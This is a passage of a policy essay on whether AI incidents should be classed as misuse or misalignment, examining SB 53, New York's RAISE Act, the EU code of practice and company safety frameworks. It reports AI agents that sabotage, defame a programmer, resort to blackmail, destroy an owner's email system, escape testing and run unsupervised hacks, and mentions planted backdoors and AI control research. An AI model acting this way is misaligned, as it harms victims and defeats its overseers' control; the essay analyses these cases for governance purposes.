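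They think some approaches could avoid the trade-off or reduce it:

- Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or manipulative inputs. This makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. But if the model's goals were bad to begin with, greater stability could make them harder to change.
- AI control limits the damage that a model can do even if it is misaligned, so it depends less on shaping the model's goals.
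- Some social measures may reduce one risk without increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". They include slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, making companies liable for harm and checking customers' identities.

They also propose a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over an AI's behaviour.

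If they are right, a developer can't choose the two sets of defences independently. For example, a company that makes its model more corrigible should also protect the weights more carefully, because the model would be more useful to anyone who stole it. The two sets remain useful, but the company has to check how each defence in one affects the other.

### Separate tests and joint tests

The trade-off also shows why researchers need to distinguish misuse from misalignment. Suppose a team gives a model 100 harmful requests, then 100 innocent tasks that each offer a chance to misbehave. The model helps with 20 of the requests and misbehaves in 20 of the tasks. After a change in training, it helps with 32 requests but misbehaves in only 8 tasks. The total is 40 both times, so a single score for harmful behaviour would not change, even though criminals would get more help from the model and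 other users could trust it more.

Researchers already test for unprompted misconduct separately from misuse. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether Anthropic's audits could find models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but five models are a small sample, and a saboteur that hid its behaviour would be harder to catch. A test of how often the models helped criminals would have measured misuse instead.

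Merging the categories could also make findings harder to interpret. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments with planted backdoors as evidence that models can learn "deceptive alignment", which it defines as carrying out an attacker's instructions when a trigger appears. A reader could easily conclude that researchers had watched a model develop its own secret aims. The experiments showed that standard safety training failed to remove a fault the researchers had planted, not that such a fault would arise by itself.

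Thinking about misuse and misalignment together would mainly help by prompting more tests that include both a malicious user and an unreliable agent. Lamerton and Roger come close to such a test. Their models encouraged users to commit political violence or sabotage in about 70% of conversations with users whose extreme views would benefit a chosen politician. The rate was at most 2.5% with other users, and at most 1% when the user's extremism concerned a different politician.

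Auditors who examined only the user or only the model could easily miss this danger. Even auditors who knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour, but not which politician the model favoured, found nothing in the standard tests. But the model's advice suits the extremist, so these results don't cover an agent that commits an extra crime its user would have forbidden.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent destroyed its owner's email system while protecting a secret for someone else. The outsider's secret and the agent's poor judgement together caused the harm, though the outsider may not have meant any.

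A more complete experiment would run the same task in four versions, with an honest or a malicious user and a reliable or an unreliable agent, and with all the defences switched on. If *H* is the share of runs that end in harm, the extra harm from the combination is:

*H*(both) − *H*(malicious user only) − *H*(unreliable agent only) + *H*(neither)

Suppose harm occurs in 1% of runs with neither a malicious user nor an unreliable agent, 10% with only a malicious user and 8% with only an unreliable agent. If the two effects simply added up, harm would occur in 17% of runs with both. If it actually occurred in 40%, the combination would account for the other 23 percentage points, and the developer would need defences designed for it. Researchers would have to vary the user's intent and the agent's reliability separately to run this experiment, so even a joint test requires treating the two as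 distinct.

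## What replacing the categories would cost law and company policy

A government may need to pass a law to replace the categories, while researchers can change theirs between experiments. The difficulty depends on how much existing rules rely on the split between misuse and misalignment. The main American laws rely on it less than one might expect, and the European Union's code treats the two as causes that can combine. Company policies rely on the split more than these laws and the code do.

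### Lines in the law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with findings that mention risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". That is close to misuse and misalignment, but the binding part of the law doesn't repeat the pair. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

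- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with weapons will usually be misuse, and evading control will usually be misalignment. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers both categories, since it applies to an agent that robs a bank because a gang told it to and to one that decides to do so by itself. In effect, California has set a high threshold for AI autonomy and left out human intent.

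New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

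Read literally, the line on autonomy covers criminals who leave an AI agent unsupervised but not those who supervise it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work, but people approved the main steps. If a similar campaign destroyed two billion dollars' worth of equipment, the attackers' approvals might count as "meaningful human oversight". The attack would then fall outside the definition, since the model would not have helped with a weapon on the list or evaded anyone's control. A court could hold that oversight only counts if the overseer is trying to prevent harm, but the law doesn't specify whose oversight it means.

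### The European code

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that they may also comply in other ways and that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The weapons and cyberattack entries mention "malicious actors", and the loss-of-control entry mentions misalignment. But the weapons entry also covers accidents, and the manipulation entry does not specify whether a person or the model intends to manipulate anyone.

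Signatories must also consider where each risk comes from. Samwald and colleagues group the sources as follows:

- Capabilities are what the model can do, such as hack, deceive people or operate autonomously.
- Propensities are what it tends to do. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have.
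- Affordances and context include the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, and how many people might misuse it and why.

A source can create a risk "alone or in combination with other factors", so a company can plan for a malicious customer, a lawless model and an absent supervisor in one scenario without deciding which is the main cause. The thief's agent shows why it helps to list lawlessness separately. When the agent tries to empty the stolen accounts, it is acting lawlessly, but it isn't misaligned with the thief's intent.

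The code's security rules go further and group people and AIs together. They define insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems". Examples include disgruntled employees and models that copy their own weights. The hypothetical theft in which a model recruits an engineer fits that definition regardless of who led it.

The code is still not a graded scheme, because it lists autonomy and misalignment as sources of risk but gives no scale for either. Companies must set tiers for the level of risk, but they can decide how to measure the factors that determine that level.

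The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a company two days to report that its model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This order suits mixed cases because investigators can usually establish the damage long before they know what the user or the model was trying to do.

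### Company frameworks

The large AI companies publish rules about when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's rules keep the two categories most explicitly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has misuse thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its misalignment thresholds concern whether a model can reason about its situation well enough to undermine human control. The thresholds for models that speed up AI research belong to both categories, since a person could misuse such a model and the model could also act on its own.

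OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its thresholds by capability, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It separates misuse from misalignment in its safeguards, listing one set against malicious users and another against a misaligned model. This fits the earlier finding that the label matters most in choosing a defence. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with chemical and biological weapons separately from sabotage by the model.

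Companies could add graded scales to these frameworks without a new law. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds, which may have several tiers. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to a million dollars per violation, and one that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promised extra safeguards whenever an agent scored 4 for autonomy would have to keep that promise, which gives it a reason to describe the scale vaguely or not adopt one.

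### Testing the rules on MJ Rathbun

The MJ Rathbun case is a useful test because nobody can prove whether the agent's operator ordered its attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have given the operator any duties, since both apply to companies that develop models. The operator used models from several providers. Suppose both texts covered one of those providers.

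SB 53 requires the company to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. This includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The company wouldn't have to report a defamatory article under these definitions. Shambaugh could have reported it himself, but the state doesn't have to review reports from the public.

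The EU code probably wouldn't have required a report either. A false article about a named European might break data protection law, which could trigger the 15-day deadline. But that deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the operator had set up the agent so that no provider saw everything it did.

Whether the operator ordered the article is the most disputed fact in the affair, but under both texts it has no effect on whether anyone had to report what happened.

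Whether the operator asked for the agent's action can start to matter when the harm is much greater. Suppose the agent retaliates against a drug company's programmers with an article claiming that a common heart medicine is contaminated, and 60 people die after they stop taking it. The article isn't a cyberattack, and whether it would be murder or assault if a human wrote it depends on what that human knew and wanted. If the operator never asked for the article, the developer may have to report the deaths as a loss of control, a term that SB 53 doesn't define. If the operator ordered it, "loss of control" is a poor description, and the developer might have nothing to report.

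In another version, the agent breaks into the software project and plants a fault that causes two billion dollars of damage. Whether SB 53 applies here depends instead on supervision. The law covers an attack by an agent left alone overnight, whether or not the operator ordered it, but may not cover one in which the operator approved every step.

| What happens | Report under SB 53? | Report under the EU code? |
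|---|---|---|
| Defamatory article, ordered or not | No | Probably not |
| 60 deaths, article not ordered | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | Yes, within 10 days |
| 60 deaths, article ordered | Doubtful | Yes, within 10 days |
| $2 billion cyberattack, agent unsupervised | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 5 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure |
| $2 billion cyberattack, operator approves each step | Doubtful | Yes, within 5 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure |

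If the two billion dollars were only a fall in share prices, the loss would not count under California's SB 53, which excludes the value of equity.

The EU code applies more consistently because it starts with the harm. It is unclear how SB 53 applies in some cases where it relies on something like misalignment, and in some where it relies on autonomy. Replacing a category with a dimension such as autonomy therefore doesn't guarantee fewer gaps, and in the cyberattack case the gap comes from relying on autonomy.

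### What a change would cost

A law based on graded dimensions still has to specify when a duty begins. "No meaningful human oversight" is already a threshold on a scale, as an autonomy score of 4 would be. Using several scales also makes the rule harder to write. Four scales with five steps each allow 625 combinations, and a legislature would have to decide which of them require a report. It could set thresholds for intent and divergence alone, but those would largely bring back the old categories.

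Changing the definitions would also take time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, but those definitions only determine which models and companies the law covers. The legislature itself would have to amend the clause on unsupervised conduct. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless the legislature uses a faster procedure.

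Penalties are a smaller obstacle to replacing the categories than they first appear. Criminal courts need to know what a person intended, and no scheme for classifying AI incidents will change that. But SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* punish developers for violations such as failing to report an incident or publish a document, and the penalty depends mainly on how severe the violation is. The RAISE Act allows up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. A developer's state of mind matters mainly because both laws excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A scheme that scores human intent separately would suit criminal law well, since its intent scale copies the distinctions criminal law makes. Ngo's idea of misaligned coalitions would be a poor fit, because a prosecutor has to charge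 particular people with what they each did and knew.

Changing the categories would also make statistics from before and after the change hard to compare. California must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If a state reported 40 cases of misuse one year and 55 cases with high human intent the next, readers couldn't tell whether malicious use had grown or the new definition was wider. When health statisticians moved to a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, they dealt with this problem by coding a sample of death certificates under both editions. Incident databases could do the same, though they would have to classify some incidents twice. The change would cause the least disruption now, while there are few official figures.

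Disputes over scores would be the hardest problem to avoid. Even Cihon and colleagues' raters, who had no stake in the answer, sometimes disagreed about autonomy. If a score of 4 triggered a report and 3 didn't, a company's lawyers would argue for 3. The company might also pay somebody to click "approve" all day, which would lower the score without making anybody safer. SB 53 uses the word "meaningful" to exclude that kind of supervision, but people can argue about that word too. Courts are used to such words, though, and could apply "meaningful oversight" much as they apply "reasonable care", whereas they have less experience deciding whether an agent should score 3 or 4.

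### What keeping the categories costs

The Hugging Face attack is the obvious example of an event the rules didn't cover. California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The attack was not reportable because of the law's harm threshold, not because of the two categories. It was a cyberattack that no human directed, so it fits the clause on unsupervised conduct quite well, but it did not cause 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". A lower threshold for harm or a duty to report near misses would have made the attack reportable, but scoring the agents for autonomy and divergence would not have.

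OpenAI itself later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these is law yet, and the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) doesn't propose sorting incidents differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published the same month with Scott Singer as lead writer, also calls for making sure that governments receive enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to triage that information as one of the choices California has to make early.

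The categories are more to blame when a label draws attention away from one of the parties. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight and ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had worked hard to address "misaligned model activity" and that every major AI laboratory had faced the same problem.

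Both descriptions could be correct, and a database that recorded only "misalignment" would leave out the conduct that the lawsuit is about. But the attorney general didn't need a new category to bring the case, because older laws covered careless and deceptive companies.

A single label can also help a company shift blame. The RAISE Act does not stop a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor is responsible for a harm. If the official record labeled the thief's case only as "misuse", the developer could point to the thief and say little about why its model chose blackmail. Adding the label "misalignment" would make that harder.

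A model could stay below a company framework's separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment and still be dangerous when a malicious person gives it a vague order. The company could add a test for the two risks combined and keep both thresholds.

### Personality disorders

Psychiatrists have tried both keeping categories of personality disorder and replacing them with dimensions. The American manual, DSM-5, kept ten types in its main section in 2013 and put a dimensional model in a separate section for newer proposals. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022, replaced nearly all the old types, such as paranoid and dissocial, with a single diagnosis that clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. They can also add traits such as detachment or disinhibition. Many clinicians objected to losing borderline personality disorder, which they used in choosing treatment,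 so the organization let them record a "borderline pattern" beside the grade.

Studies of the new systems are fairly encouraging. In the field trials for DSM-5, Regier and colleagues (2013) found chance-corrected agreement of 0.54 on the old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. Buer Christensen and colleagues (2018) had trained interviewers use the severity scale from DSM-5's dimensional model. Agreement was very high when raters watched the same recorded interview, and lower but still good when a second person re-interviewed the patient. The two studies used different methods, so they don't show that grades are more reliable than types. In a study by Hansen and colleagues (2019), 163 mental health professionals compared the two editions of the ICD and rated the graded one slightly more useful. Those ratings are opinions about convenience, so they don't show that patients did better.

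The comparison with AI incidents is weak in several ways. A psychiatrist can see a patient again next month, but an incident happens once and the operator may delete the logs. Patients seldom have lawyers arguing for a milder grade. Most importantly, ICD-11 grades how severe one condition is in one person. The equivalent for AI would be a scale for the size of the harm, which would not describe how a user's intentions and a model's departures combined to cause it. The return of the borderline label is more instructive because it shows that people who adopt a scale may still want an old category to help them decide what to do next.

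### Labels with scores beside them

A regulator or a database could use overlapping labels and record scores next to them. Whether a company had to report would depend only on the harm. The company would then mark misuse and misalignment separately as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and state whose intentions it had used as the standard. Scores would come last, with a separate row for each harm, and investigators could revise them as evidence came in.

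For the thief's agent, the record would have "yes" for both labels, if the agent's training explains the blackmail, and these rows:

| Harm | Human intent | Specificity | AI autonomy | Divergence from the thief's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted theft | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Blackmail | 1–2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The labels alone would show that both the thief and the agent were at fault. The rows also show that the thief planned the theft and that the agent came up with the blackmail, which matters to a court sentencing the thief and to a developer deciding what to retrain.

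Keeping the labels and adding scores alongside them avoids most of the problems of a full replacement. Old and new records stay comparable, provided that the database keeps the labels' definitions. Legal thresholds don't change, and companies have less reason to dispute a score because no duty depends on it. SB 53 lists what California's reporting form must include, such as the date and the reasons the incident qualifies, but doesn't forbid further questions. The state could therefore probably add voluntary ones without a new law.

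Scoring incidents also has drawbacks. If scoring an incident takes half an hour and two people score each one separately, a thousand incidents would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Companies may leave voluntary questions blank, especially the one about their own negligence. And an event like the Hugging Face attack would not be scored if it fell below the threshold of harm for being recorded.

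Scoring each incident twice would at least show which scales people can use consistently. If raters usually agreed about autonomy but not about intent, a regulator could begin to base duties on the autonomy score and leave intent to the courts.
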